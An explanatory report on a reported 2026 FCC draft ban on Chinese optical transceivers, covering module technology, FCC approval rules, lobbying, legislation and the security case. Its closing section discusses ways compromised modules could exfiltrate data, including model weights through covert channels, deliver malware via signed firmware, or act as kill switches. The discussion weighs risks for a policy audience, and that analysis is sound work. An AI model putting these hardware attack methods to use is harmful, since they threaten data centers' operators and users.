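# The draft US ban on Chinese-made devices in data centers (August 2026)

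## Optical transceivers and the approval that imported electronics need

On August 4, Reuters reported in *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. These small modules link machines in a data center by optical fiber. Officials hoped to publish the ban by the end of the year, but Reuters's four anonymous sources stressed that the FCC could still change or shelve it.

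The impact of such a ban depends on how many of these modules an AI data center uses and on what the FCC's approval rules treat as a new model.

### Inside the module

An optical transceiver, or optical module, is a metal-cased plug about as long as a finger that converts between the electrical signals chips use and the light that optical fiber carries. It slides into a socket on the front of a network switch (the machine that directs traffic between computers) or on a server's network card. Each end of the fiber needs one, and each converts in both directions at once.

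An 800-gigabit module, a common size in current AI data centers, receives data from the switch's main chip on eight parallel electrical lanes, each carrying about 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) per second. The actual rate is slightly higher, at 106.25 gigabits per second per lane, because Ethernet adds extra bits that the far end can use to repair errors. Each pulse takes one of four voltage levels and so carries two bits, which means each lane carries 53.125 billion pulses per second.

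At such speeds, even a few inches of circuit board smear the pulses into one another. Inside the module, a digital signal processor undoes the smearing and retimes the pulses. A laser supplies a steady beam, and a modulator varies its brightness among four levels in step with the pulses. Some modules combine the laser and modulator on one chip, often made of the semiconductor indium phosphide. Cheaper short-range modules have no modulator and vary the laser's current instead. The light then travels down a fiber, which each lane has to itself or shares with lanes of other colors, depending on the design.

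In the module at the far end, a photodetector turns the light into a faint electrical current, and an amplifier strengthens it. The module's signal processor then determines which of the four levels each pulse had and sends the restored signal to the receiving switch over eight electrical lanes.

The signal processor and the microcontroller in a module run software, but the parts in the light path do not. The signal processor's firmware, the code built into a device, controls how it corrects the signal. The microcontroller is a tiny computer that keeps the laser at the right temperature and current. The switch reaches it through the management interface, a slow two-wire connection separate from the eight fast lanes. The switch uses this connection to read the module's memory (maker, serial number, temperature, strength of the incoming light), write settings and, on many current modules, load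 new firmware. The security case for a ban depends largely on these programmable parts.

### Why AI clusters need so many

Developers train large AI models on thousands of accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. These accelerators have to keep combining their results. Tom's Hardware, in *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*, describes processors exchanging huge volumes of data several times a second. As the speed of each lane in a cable approaches 200 gigabits per second, passive copper becomes impractical beyond a meter or two, roughly the distance within a rack. Most longer links use fiber, with a transceiver at each end.

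### A worked example: 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 accelerators, each with one 800-gigabit port, and switches with 64 such ports. To avoid bottlenecks, the designer gives every switch below the top layer 32 ports going up and 32 going down.

- **Accelerators to leaf switches, the bottom layer:** one link per accelerator makes 10,000 links, and at 32 accelerators per switch the cluster needs 313 leaf switches.
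- **Leaf switches to spine switches, the middle layer:** capacity must not shrink on the way up, so this takes about 10,000 links again.
- **Spine switches to core switches, the top layer:** with 64 ports, a spine switch can reach at most 64 leaf switches, so two layers alone would serve only 64 × 32 = 2,048 accelerators. A cluster of 10,000 needs the third layer, and with it another 10,000 links or so.

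That comes to 30,000 links. Each has two ends, which makes 60,000 transceivers, or six for every accelerator.

In practice, designers economize on transceivers. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described the network behind its Llama 3 models. It again has three layers and joins eight groups of 3,072 GPUs, with full capacity inside each group but only a seventh of that capacity in the top layer. Meta's ports ran at 400 gigabits per second, but the same proportions can be applied here. For 10,000 accelerators, they give 10,000 + 10,000 + 1,429 links, or about 43,000 transceivers. Meta also put 16 GPUs and a switch in each rack, close enough to connect with copper. Using copper instead of fiber for those links would reduce the count to about 23,000.

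Bigger switches also help. Nvidia sells one with 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second each, and two layers of these switches can provide 144 × 72 = 10,368 connections, enough for the whole example cluster.

| Design for 10,000 accelerators | Optical links | Transceivers |
|---|---|---|
| Three full layers, 64-port switches | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Two full layers, 144-port switches | 20,000 | 40,000 |
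| Three layers in Meta's proportions | about 21,400 | about 43,000 |
| The same, with copper inside the racks | about 11,400 | about 23,000 |

So six modules per accelerator is a high figure, and an economical design needs only a little over two, excluding the separate networks for storage and management. The largest clusters have hundreds of thousands of processors, according to Tom's Hardware. At these ratios, 100,000 accelerators would need about 230,000 to 600,000 modules.

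Vendors are already moving quickly from 800-gigabit modules to 1.6-terabit ones, which double the speed by running eight lanes at about 200 gigabits each. A ban that exempts existing models would therefore affect the fastest equipment first.

### Co-packaged optics

A pluggable module sits at the edge of the switch, so the electrical signal has to cross the circuit board to reach it, and the signal processor uses power to correct the resulting distortion. Co-packaged optics shorten that distance to a few millimeters by putting the parts that convert between electricity and light in the same package as the switch chip. Fiber runs from there to the front panel. The design saves power but makes repairs harder. A technician can swap a dead pluggable module in seconds, perhaps for one from a different maker, while a failed co-packaged part may mean replacing a much larger piece of the switch.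 Lasers fail more often than most parts, so designers often keep them in a separate pluggable unit. Tom's Hardware expects co-packaged optics to spread from switches to accelerators eventually. They would also complicate an import ban, because the optics would arrive inside a switch rather than as separate transceivers, and the wording of a rule about transceivers would determine whether it covered that switch.

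### What the FCC approves

The FCC has authority over imported electronics because its job includes preventing radio interference. Any circuit that switches on and off quickly leaks some radio energy, and a badly designed one can interfere with other people's radios. According to the FCC's *Approval Guide*, a device model therefore needs the agency's approval, called equipment authorization, before anyone may import or market it in the United States. The law firm Wiley notes in its *Covered List Roundup* of October 2026 that the requirement covers virtually every product that emits radio energy, even unintentionally.

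Devices are approved by one of two routes. Under certification, a laboratory that the FCC recognizes tests the device, and a private certification body reviews the results and issues a grant, which goes into an FCC database. The other route, the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, is less demanding. A responsible company tests the device or has a laboratory do it, vouches for the product, and keeps the paperwork. The company must be in the United States, and for an imported product it is usually the importer. It does not have to send the FCC a sample or test data unless the agency asks, according to *Equipment Authorization Procedures* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

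A transceiver contains no radio transmitter, so the supplier's declaration is probably the route for it. It is less clear whether a module needs its own approval. The FCC rules in the eCFR exempt subassemblies of digital devices from the technical standards unless they are marketed as part of a system, in which case the whole system must comply. In *GBIC, SFP (Mini-GBIC), QSFP+, XENPAK, and XFP Regulatory Compliance*, Extreme Networks certifies that its older pluggable modules meet the FCC's emission limits "when installed into Extreme products". This is consistent with treating a module as part of a switch, but it doesn't show how the FCC would treat one that a data center buys separately.

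The FCC's prohibition on approving equipment it has listed as a security risk also covers equipment that would otherwise be exempt from approval. A Chinese supplier therefore could not get a listed transceiver into the country by arguing that the device never needed approval.

### What the Covered List does to an approval

That list of security risks, called the Covered List, contains communications equipment and services that the US government has judged an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of people in the United States. It gives the approval system a purpose beyond preventing radio interference. Under the Secure Networks Act, the FCC publishes the list but can add to it only after a qualified national security body makes a formal finding, known as a National Security Determination. Equipment on the list cannot get a new authorization, and nobody may lawfully import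 or market it without one, so a listing works as an import ban.

Some entries on the FCC's list name companies, most famously Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has also added whole types of product made abroad, whoever makes them, beginning with drones. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that a product counts as "foreign-produced" under these entries if it fails the US government's test for a domestic end product, so a device designed in California and assembled in Thailand is foreign. Arnold & Porter's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) suggests that the transceiver ban may use the same mechanism. The law firm bases this on press reports about an unpublished draft, and an entry naming particular Chinese companies would work differently.

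*Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an FCC order of July 2026, barred new devices that contain certain "logic-bearing" parts from companies named on the Covered List, and those parts may include optical transceivers. The order's definition covers parts that use digital techniques and timing pulses faster than 9,000 per second, a rate that an 800-gigabit module exceeds by a factor of millions. Two of the comments that the FCC cites give optical transceivers as an example of such parts. 观察者网's *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), a commentary carried by the Chinese news site Guancha, concludes that most modern high-speed modules probably qualify because of their signal processors and control chips, but notes that the FCC has not declared all transceivers restricted. As of early August 2026, the Covered List had no entry for transceivers and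 did not name the main Chinese transceiver makers.

### Why new models stop and old ones stay

The FCC approves models, and an approval covers every later unit that is identical to the one tested. The law defines "identical" as the same apart from the variation that mass production normally causes. A factory can therefore ship hundreds of thousands of units of an approved module without applying again.

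A listing blocks new approvals but leaves existing ones in force. When the FCC listed foreign-made consumer routers in March, it explained in a fact sheet that shops could keep importing and selling models that already had approval, and that households could keep using the routers they owned (FCC, 2026). The same would apply to data centers. Equipment authorization governs import and marketing, so a listing does not by itself require anyone to remove modules already in use. Removing installed equipment takes a separate measure, such as the program through which Congress paid small carriers to remove their Huawei and ZTE equipment.

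The restrictions on new models also limit changes to models already approved. Morrison Foerster reads the rules as requiring fresh authorization for any new model *or variant*. The FCC normally lets manufacturers make minor changes under an existing approval, but it no longer allows this for listed equipment. The July 2026 order confirms that the prohibition also covers a change that would turn an unlisted product into a listed one. In the order's example, a company that certified a drone while building it in the United States cannot later move production abroad under the same approval. If transceivers got the same kind of entry, a supplier would probably need special permission to put a different signal processor into an approved 800-gigabit module, even though the buyer might never notice the change.

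Under the strict version of this rule, a firmware update counts as a change, so a listing could block security fixes for equipment already in use. The FCC has issued waivers that let previously approved drones and routers receive software and firmware updates until January 1, 2029, and it has proposed making that permission permanent. Its waivers for hardware changes have been narrower. In May 2026, because of parts shortages, it began allowing limited hardware changes to approved routers for a year, and in October, according to Wiley, it allowed the first hardware change to an approved robot. None of these waivers covers transceivers, so their makers would need the FCC to grant similar ones.

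Approved models are not permanently protected. An FCC order that took effect on December 26, 2025 created a procedure for stopping further import and marketing of listed equipment that already has approval, while letting owners keep using what they have (FCC, 2025). The agency would have to use that procedure separately. Even if it never did, the exemption for old models would lose value as data centers moved to faster equipment, according to the commentary in 观察者网.

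It is also hard in practice to tell old models from new ones. The FCC's database lists certified devices with the date of the grant. Devices approved by a supplier's declaration do not have to appear in any FCC register, so if transceivers are approved this way, the evidence that a model predates a ban may be a test report in the importer's own files. In its July 2026 order, the FCC asks for comment on a proposal to make companies register such devices.

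## What the draft would do, and what has happened to it since August 2026

The FCC has not published the draft, so almost everything known about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Reuters reported in August, citing four sources, that the FCC was writing the measure and that it would take effect on publication. Officials were aiming for the end of 2026, though the FCC might still change or drop it.

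For an ordinary rule, the FCC publishes a proposal, collects comments and then votes on a final version. A Covered List entry can skip those steps because, as Morrison Foerster notes, the FCC has to carry out national security agencies' determinations. A ban with immediate effect therefore sounds more like a Covered List entry. Without a published proposal, companies opposed to the ban have to argue against a text they have probably not seen.

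POLITICO separately confirmed the story. In *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, Hendel and Desrochers (2026) cited three industry officials familiar with the administration's deliberations, who said the government might add transceivers to its list of foreign companies and equipment it considers a security risk. That description matches the Covered List. But the officials said the administration was still weighing whether to act, a weaker claim than Reuters's report that a ban was already being drafted. Some of them may also have been among Reuters's four sources, so the two reports may rest on fewer than seven people.

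### A ban on every new model, with exemptions

Reuters also reported that the FCC would bar imports of all new transceiver models, whoever makes them, and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu picked up this detail.

This seemingly roundabout way to ban Chinese products resembles the FCC's recent category bans, which Badgi (2026) discusses in *The FCC Covered List*. According to Morrison Foerster, the category bans name no country, although people in the industry widely understand them to be about China. A supplier can apply for a Conditional Approval, an exemption granted by the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security.

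A category ban probably appeals to the government because it is hard to evade. Each supplier has to show that it deserves an exemption, so the FCC doesn't have to keep track of named companies' subsidiaries, new brands and relabeled products. But the ban also initially covers companies the government has no objection to, such as American ones that assemble their modules abroad.

The draft's effect would therefore depend heavily on how the exemptions work, which is unclear from the public accounts. If the FCC wrote them into the Covered List entry, exempt suppliers could keep launching products without interruption, but if each supplier had to apply for a Conditional Approval after publication, American and allied companies with factories abroad might have to delay new models while they waited.

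### Whether "Chinese" refers to the maker or the factory

The reports also don't specify what makes a transceiver Chinese. Reuters generally wrote of "Chinese" transceivers, but *US weighs Chinese optical transceiver ban* (Li, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, uses "Chinese-made", which suggests that the criterion is where the device is produced. One Reuters story from November mentions a plan to bar imports "from China" in its first sentence and a ban on "Chinese" transceivers in its second.

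The difference matters because the big Chinese suppliers also manufacture outside China. In *“易中天”市值跌超1000亿元，美国禁令或扰乱光模块供应生态*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 郑 and 张 (2026) reported that Zhongji Innolight, the largest of these suppliers, began building capacity abroad in 2019 and that its Thai factory can now handle full deliveries. Its rival Eoptolink is also expanding in Thailand. The table shows whether a new model could enter the US market under three possible versions of the rule.

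| New model | Rule based on the maker's nationality | Rule based on the place of production | Ban on all foreign-produced models, with exemptions for non-Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, factory in China | No | No | No |
| Chinese company, factory in Thailand | No | Yes | No |
| American company, factory in China | Yes | No | Only with an exemption |
| American company, factory in Thailand | Yes | Yes | Only with an exemption |
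| Chinese company, factory in the United States | No | Yes | Yes, if it passes the test for a domestic end product |

The design that Reuters described corresponds to the last column. Huxiu's commentary interprets the exemption for non-Chinese suppliers as a sign that the FCC is targeting Chinese brands rather than everything assembled in China. 观察者网 reaches a similar conclusion from the existing category bans, which in principle cover anything produced outside the United States unless the supplier has a Conditional Approval. On either argument, Innolight could not avoid the ban by shipping from Thailand. This is an inference from a press report and earlier bans, and a differently worded entry could change the result.

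An exemption based on nationality would also need a rule about ownership. Dongshan Precision, a Chinese company, for example, entered the transceiver business by buying the module maker Source Photonics. The FCC or the exempting department would have to decide whether a supplier with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese, and perhaps how large a Chinese shareholding it would accept.

### Parts, existing stock and other equipment

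It is also unclear whether the ban would cover parts. 观察者网 notes that the FCC's drone entry covers critical components as well as complete drones. If the FCC took the same approach here, it could block an American module that contained a Chinese optical subassembly. TFC Optical, a Chinese company that makes components for module manufacturers, told Yicai that a ban might affect its customers more directly than itself. That is plausible if the FCC bans only finished modules, but much less so if it also bans parts.

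Huxiu's commentary also lists as open questions what counts as a new model and what happens to stock that has already cleared customs. The existing Covered List rules, which exempt approved models but not modified versions of them, partly answer both. The FCC could still write different terms for transceivers.

The reports name no other data center device. Some headlines have suggested a wider ban, including Reuters's own in August, which referred to "Chinese data center devices". But the stories underneath are about transceivers, and nothing in them indicates that the FCC is drafting a ban on Chinese servers, switches or cooling equipment. (It has separately barred new foreign-made power inverters.)

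*FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) also got the stage of the process wrong in its headline. On August 11, when the article was written, the FCC had not publicly proposed anything. At the FCC, a proposal is a published document that anyone can read and comment on, whereas Reuters had reported an internal draft. If the FCC uses the Covered List, it may never publish a proposal.

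### First reactions

The suppliers' first statements were consistent with the draft being unpublished. Innolight told Yicai on August 5 that it had checked and that the FCC had issued no restrictions in this field. Eoptolink said it could not yet tell whether the news was true. By midday in China, Innolight's shares had fallen 7.6 percent and Eoptolink's 5.7 percent. Shares of Coherent and Lumentum, two American makers of optical components and modules, had risen about 15 percent before the US market opened on August 4, according to Huxiu's commentary. The commentary also warned that few shares trade at that hour, so small orders can move prices a lot.

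Some Chinese analysts doubted that the ban would happen. The telecommunications team at the brokerage Guotai Haitong told clients that optical communications depends heavily on a global supply chain and that the chance of a blanket restriction was close to zero. But the measure Reuters described is narrower. It would leave approved models on sale and exempt many suppliers, so it could still be adopted even if a blanket ban is very unlikely.

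The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group for technology companies, wrote to the FCC on August 13. It asked the agency to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to its Covered List, and warned that supply disruptions could slow data center construction and weaken the US lead in AI. The letter, one of the few documents in this story with a named author, shows that the industry expected the FCC to use the Covered List, though it does not prove that the FCC had decided to.

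### The White House meeting

Several of the largest buyers met privately with staff of the National Security Council and the White House's science and technology office to explain what a ban would do to their supply chains. The meeting took place in September, according to 凤凰网's *微软游说美政府叫停中国光模块拟议禁令，称或拖慢AI数据中心建设* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters's reporting.

The public learned of it two months later from a Reuters story, which AsiaOne ran on November 11 as *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). The story must have appeared by November 10, the date on Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*, which cites it. Reuters at first identified only Microsoft as a participant. About a week later it added Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and Cisco, which makes network switches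 and routers.

The group included four of the largest buyers of these modules and a manufacturer of the equipment the modules plug into. None of the six companies has described the meeting publicly. Microsoft declined to comment, and the other five did not respond to Reuters.

### A different FCC rule in September

In mid-September the matter briefly seemed to be over. 권 (2026), *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, relayed a South China Morning Post story that the FCC had completed new equipment authorization rules and left out optical transceivers. The next day Digitimes published Lee and Cheng (2026), *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, whose title suggests the same.

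The September rules were a separate measure that tightened the requirements for some equipment connected with companies on the Covered List. Innolight and Eoptolink were not on that list when Reuters reported the draft in August. The rules left out transceivers, but the FCC could still list them later as a category. In November, Reuters reported that the agency was still working on the ban.

### Bills in Congress

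On September 25, four senators introduced a bill on the same devices, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out* (2026). The sponsors were Republicans John Cornyn and Dave McCormick and Democrats John Fetterman and Ruben Gallego. The bill would stop the federal government from equipping its sensitive systems with transceivers from Innolight and Eoptolink. The secretaries of commerce and defense could add other companies.

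According to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used* (2026), which draws on a press release, the bill extends an existing restriction on federal purchases of semiconductors. That restriction is probably Section 5949 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, which covers products containing chips from certain Chinese manufacturers. The new bill would give suppliers five years to develop alternatives and allow waivers where supply or national security required them.

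The bill is much narrower than the reported FCC ban. It covers what the government buys for its own critical systems, names two companies, and allows five years to adapt. The FCC ban would cover a whole category of devices from the day of publication and keep new models from every American buyer, including private data centers. Buyers could still purchase approved models under the FCC ban, but no such exception appears in published descriptions of the bill. Passing the bill would therefore not make the FCC ban redundant.

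The House Armed Services Committee had already added a related amendment to its version of the annual defense bill in June. Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) describes the amendment, by Representative Pat Harrigan, which would prohibit the Defense Department and its contractors from buying or using Chinese optical fiber. It covers the glass strands that connect transceivers but not the transceivers themselves.

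Some members of Congress want the FCC to go ahead anyway. In a social media post that Reuters quoted in November, the House Select Committee on China urged the agency to keep new China-linked transceivers out of American networks. "China-linked" is a looser term than "Chinese" or "Chinese-made" and would presumably cover transceivers from the Thai factories.

### The 3.2-terabit option

The most important new detail about the draft's content emerged in October, when Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese transceivers capable of 3.2 terabits per second. Two of Reuters's sources then confirmed that this threshold was under consideration.

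Such a module would be a generation beyond the 1.6-terabit models. Morgan Stanley does not expect manufacturers to increase production of 3.2-terabit modules until 2028, or data centers to install them widely until 2029. A ban with this threshold, published in December 2026, would have almost no effect on purchases for more than a year. In the meantime, Chinese suppliers could introduce new 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit models. The version that Reuters described in August would have prevented this.

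Reuters pointed out that the threshold might avoid a confrontation with both Beijing and American buyers, and would give American manufacturers time to expand. The threshold might also be easy to work around for a while. Two 1.6-terabit modules carry as much data as one 3.2-terabit module, but they fill twice as many sockets on the switch. A data center operator willing to use the extra sockets could choose Chinese modules, at least until its switches ran out of room.

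If the FCC adopts the threshold, the ban will restrict the next generation of equipment and have little effect on the current building boom. Without the threshold, the ban will begin to affect purchases as soon as buyers want a model that has no authorization yet.

### Moving forward in November

The lobbying had raised doubts about whether the government would go through with the plan, as had President Trump's softer approach to China in his second term, during which the Commerce Department shelved its own plan to restrict Chinese data center equipment. *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026), a Reuters story that AsiaOne ran on November 18, then reported that the administration intended to go ahead, citing three people familiar with the matter. They said the administration could still shelve the measure if the mood changed.

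The three sources for the report of progress were different from the two people who told Reuters about the White House meeting, where executives said that compliance could take up to a decade. The report therefore does not rest on the opponents' account of their own lobbying. Reuters attributed the momentum partly to revelations about Nvidia's chief executive, which led to new calls in Washington for a tougher line on Chinese technology.

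Reuters also described the FCC as an exception to the administration's softer approach, since the agency had barred new Chinese drones, routers, robots and power inverters within a year. A White House official declined to discuss the transceiver measure or the lobbying, but told Reuters that the FCC's recent bans had brought thousands of jobs and billions of dollars of investment in American manufacturing. That remark was about existing bans and does not confirm anything about the transceiver measure, but it suggests that the White House judges these bans by their effect on American industry as well as on security.

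Investors reacted more calmly to the November report than they had in August. Coherent's shares rose 2.2 percent and Lumentum's 1.5 percent. Investors may have already expected the news or assumed that the FCC would choose the higher threshold. The report does not indicate which version of the ban was moving forward.

News coverage up to early December 2026 showed no FCC notice on transceivers. By then, officials had less than four weeks to meet the timetable Reuters's sources had described in August.

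## The security argument against Chinese transceivers

The US government has not published its security case against Chinese transceivers, or the National Security Determination that a Covered List entry would require. Reuters's sources said only that the ban aims to keep Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service in US data centers.

Supporters outside the administration have been more specific. In Real Clear Defense's *Electro-Industrial Stack Vulnerabilities* (2026), Nate Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère of the consultancy Horizon Advisory warned that manufacturers could "maliciously program the firmware in every device". Their two examples were a kill switch that shuts down data centers and malicious code that enters AI training systems.

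The argument is that Beijing could use Chinese-made transceivers to steal data, plant malware or cut service. Transceivers carry a data center's traffic and contain software and chips that the buyer cannot fully inspect, and the Chinese state could compel a Chinese maker to tamper with them.

### What a module handles and what a buyer can check

The first premise is largely true. Almost every switch port in a modern data center runs through a transceiver, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), which counts nearly 18,500 of them in a single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Short copper links inside racks are the main exception. But an ordinary module only converts and cleans up a stream of pulses, which doesn't require detecting where messages begin and end or reading their contents.

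The second premise is also mostly right. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst quoted in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026), points out that modern modules often contain firmware, memory and a management interface. Buyers test modules before they approve a supplier, but a test only shows how a module behaves during the test, and the firmware can change afterwards. *CMIS CDB Seminar* (2024), from OIF, the industry body that maintains the standard for managing modules, describes firmware upgrades as the most common use of the channel through which a switch passes data into a module. Inspecting the chips usually means cutting them open, which destroys the sample and proves little about the next unit.

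The chips, however, are often not Chinese. Cignal AI, a market research firm, gives the example of a module that an Innolight brand sells, which contains a signal processor from Marvell and optics from Lumentum, both American companies. Counterpoint Research says the supply chain combines Western chip design with Chinese precision manufacturing.

A transceiver's signal processor handles the traffic, while its microcontroller manages the laser and normally sits outside the traffic's path. A Chinese module maker can run any firmware it likes on the microcontroller. But to read or alter traffic, it would probably have to subvert another company's signal processor or add its own chip.

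### The Chinese laws on cooperation

*China’s Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites five measures: the Counter-Espionage Law (2014), the Cybersecurity Law and the National Intelligence Law (both 2017), and the Data Security Law and a set of rules on reporting software vulnerabilities (both 2021). CSIS concludes that the Chinese state can compel technology companies to share data and to insert security flaws in their products or leave existing ones unfixed.

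Critics of China most often cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. The article does not mention backdoors or equipment sold abroad. China's vulnerability rules are more concrete and give makers of network products two days to report a newly discovered flaw to the industry ministry. Even if the maker is honest, Chinese officials may therefore learn of a weakness in a module before its American buyers do.

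Beijing rejects the critics' interpretation. In March 2019, Premier Li Keqiang told reporters that asking companies to spy on other countries was inconsistent with Chinese law, and that China had not done it and would not. The National Intelligence Law says intelligence work must follow the law and respect the rights of individuals and organizations. Chinese lawyers retained by Huawei made a similar argument to the FCC in 2018. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording of the statutes matters little if nothing in the Chinese system can stop the security services from making a demand anyway.

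Clarke's point seems stronger. A company whose executives and main factories are in China would find it very hard to refuse a secret order, whatever the statutes say. But the power to compel a company is not evidence that anyone has used it. An earlier Real Clear Defense article (2025) went further, asserting that Chinese component makers already "feed data back to the government". The best-documented cooperation involves three Chinese firms that, according to an advisory on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website, supply cyber products and services to China's military and intelligence agencies. These firms are contractors to the state, not makers of parts for American data centers.

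The Pentagon added Innolight to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026 (Fierce Network, *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*). The listing concerns the company's ties and does not require a finding that its modules are unsafe.

If Beijing can compel Chinese companies to help it, the FCC has a reason to define "Chinese" by the maker, because an order could reach Innolight's engineers whether the module came from China or Thailand. The authorities could also pressure local staff at an American company's factory in China. That risk is smaller, but a rule based only on the maker would miss it.

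### Stealing data

Large-scale data theft is the most technically demanding of the three harms, because a module would have to recognize valuable data in the stream, copy it and get it out of the building.

An 800-gigabit module passes 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, far too much to store. A malicious module would have to choose which data to keep, and that takes processing power. Two devices, neither of them malicious, show what is possible at lower speeds.

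In *FlexSFP* (2025), Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues put a programmable chip inside a 10-gigabit module to do simple network jobs such as filtering. Their test program rewrote the source address on outgoing messages and ran at the full 10 gigabits per second. The module drew about 1.5 watts, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary one, and they estimated that it would cost $250 to $300 to make. They consider speeds of 100 gigabits per second and above a challenge, because a faster chip needs more space and power and gives off more heat. They left deep inspection of message contents out of the design.

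The other device, a 1-gigabit "smart" module, was already on sale. In *Ghost in the ethernet optic*, benjojo (2022) describes buying one for about $150 and finding a small Linux computer inside. The computer could copy selected traffic and, with a more expensive software package, forward it elsewhere. The module was noticeably longer than a normal one, its case reached 55–60°C, and its computer could handle only about 125 megabits per second.

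These devices undercut Cignal AI's claim that transceivers have no capacity for storage or analysis, since they show that such functions can fit inside one. They don't show that anyone could hide the same functions in an 800-gigabit module, which is 80 times as fast as the *FlexSFP* prototype. A custom chip would be more efficient than a programmable one, but a buyer who opened the module might find it.

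Getting the data out is probably the bigger obstacle. Most fibers in an AI cluster lead to another module in the same building, so stolen data would have to leave as ordinary network traffic, past the operator's firewalls, or through a hidden channel to a receiver nearby. *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a Reuters report of undocumented cellular radios in some Chinese batteries, which would let those products send data without using the operator's network. No comparable report about transceivers appears to be public.

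Researchers have built hidden channels into similar parts:

- *Reflecthernet* (2026) describes an implant in a copper Ethernet cable that lets an attacker recover traffic in one direction by radio. The implant does nothing until the attacker probes it with two antennas and a high-end software-defined radio. It works on 100-megabit links, thousands of times slower than those in an AI cluster.
- Subramani, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstrating and Mitigating the Risk of an FEC-Based Hardware Trojan*, hid a circuit in the error-correction stage of a Wi-Fi transceiver. The legitimate receiver treats the altered signal as noise and repairs it, while a receiver that knows the scheme can extract the leaked data.
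- *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) reports the first hardware demonstration of an AI model leaking from the chip that runs it. The target was an edge device, meaning a small system outside a data center, and the leak traveled over its wireless link.

Optical links also use error correction, so the Wi-Fi result might in principle apply to them. But the attacker would still need a receiver on or near the fiber, which in a guarded data center means an insider or a second compromised device.

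If a route out did exist, even a slow one could be enough to steal a model's weights. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, come to 8 trillion bits. Sending them at 125 megabits per second, the speed benjojo's module could reach, would take about 18 hours. The module would also have to sit on a link that the weights crossed, and any single link might carry only a fraction of them.

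Encryption is the other main limit. Cignal AI says that hyperscalers often specify MACsec, a standard for encrypting traffic on each link. If the switch or network card encrypts the data before it reaches the module, the module handles only ciphertext, and a thief would learn little beyond how much traffic passed and when. Irrational Analysis, in *[Market Memo] Orange Man Attempted Chinese Transceiver Ban*, an anonymous newsletter whose author invests in the sector, claims that operators encrypt all data this way. That is probably too strong, because Converge Digest lists a MACsec project for 1.6-terabit links among OIF's new work in June 2026, which suggests that the standards for the newest equipment are still in progress.

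Links between data centers are easier to tap than links inside them because the fiber leaves the operator's premises. But Chinese companies have a smaller share of the modules for these links, which are mostly of a different type, called coherent. Cignal AI says non-Chinese companies such as Marvell, Ciena and Cisco's Acacia dominate the coherent market.

### Planting malware

To infect a switch directly, a module would have to use the management interface, over which the switch sends requests and the module responds. A compromised module could return malformed responses, which might cause the switch to run hostile code if its software mishandled them. Security researchers have found flaws of this general kind in many other devices, so such an attack is conceivable, but it would require a flaw in the switch, which someone other than the module's maker designed.

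Irrational Analysis lists three things an attacker would need to do: store a working exploit in the module, deliver it through a narrow set of permitted commands, and defeat the signed-key authentication in CMIS 5.4, the current version of the management standard. The first two are difficult, but the authentication may not stop an attack made with the manufacturer's help. A digital signature proves that firmware or a module comes from whoever holds the private key, so it can stop a thief or middleman from substituting something else. But if the manufacturer holds the key and Beijing compels it to sign malicious firmware, the signature will be valid.

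Picarsic and de La Bruyère's example of malicious code entering a training system would probably work by altering traffic as it passes through the transceiver. *FlexSFP* shows that a module can rewrite messages at 10 gigabits per second, but changing an address at a known position is much easier than finding a piece of software in transit and altering it without breaking the receiver's checks. MACsec lets the receiver detect and discard altered traffic, so it protects against this attack as well as eavesdropping.

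Malware is therefore less likely than a kill switch, but it could do more damage. An attacker who controlled a network switch might be able to open connections to the outside, which a transceiver can't do by itself.

### Cutting service

Failure on command is the most plausible of the three harms. It requires only the microcontroller, which already sets the laser's current and runs firmware that the module maker controls. The attack doesn't require any data to leave the building, and encryption doesn't prevent it. The firmware could also trigger the failure after a set time, without any signal from outside.

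Buying from several suppliers limits the damage, but the protection is limited because a link fails if the module at either end fails. Suppose half of the 60,000 modules in the 10,000-accelerator cluster described earlier came from Chinese suppliers and all of them stopped working. If the operator had mixed suppliers at random, 75 percent of the links, or 22,500 of 30,000, would fail. If it had used the same supplier at both ends of each link, 15,000 would fail. Traffic between switches can often take another path, but an accelerator with a single port would be cut off if its link failed.

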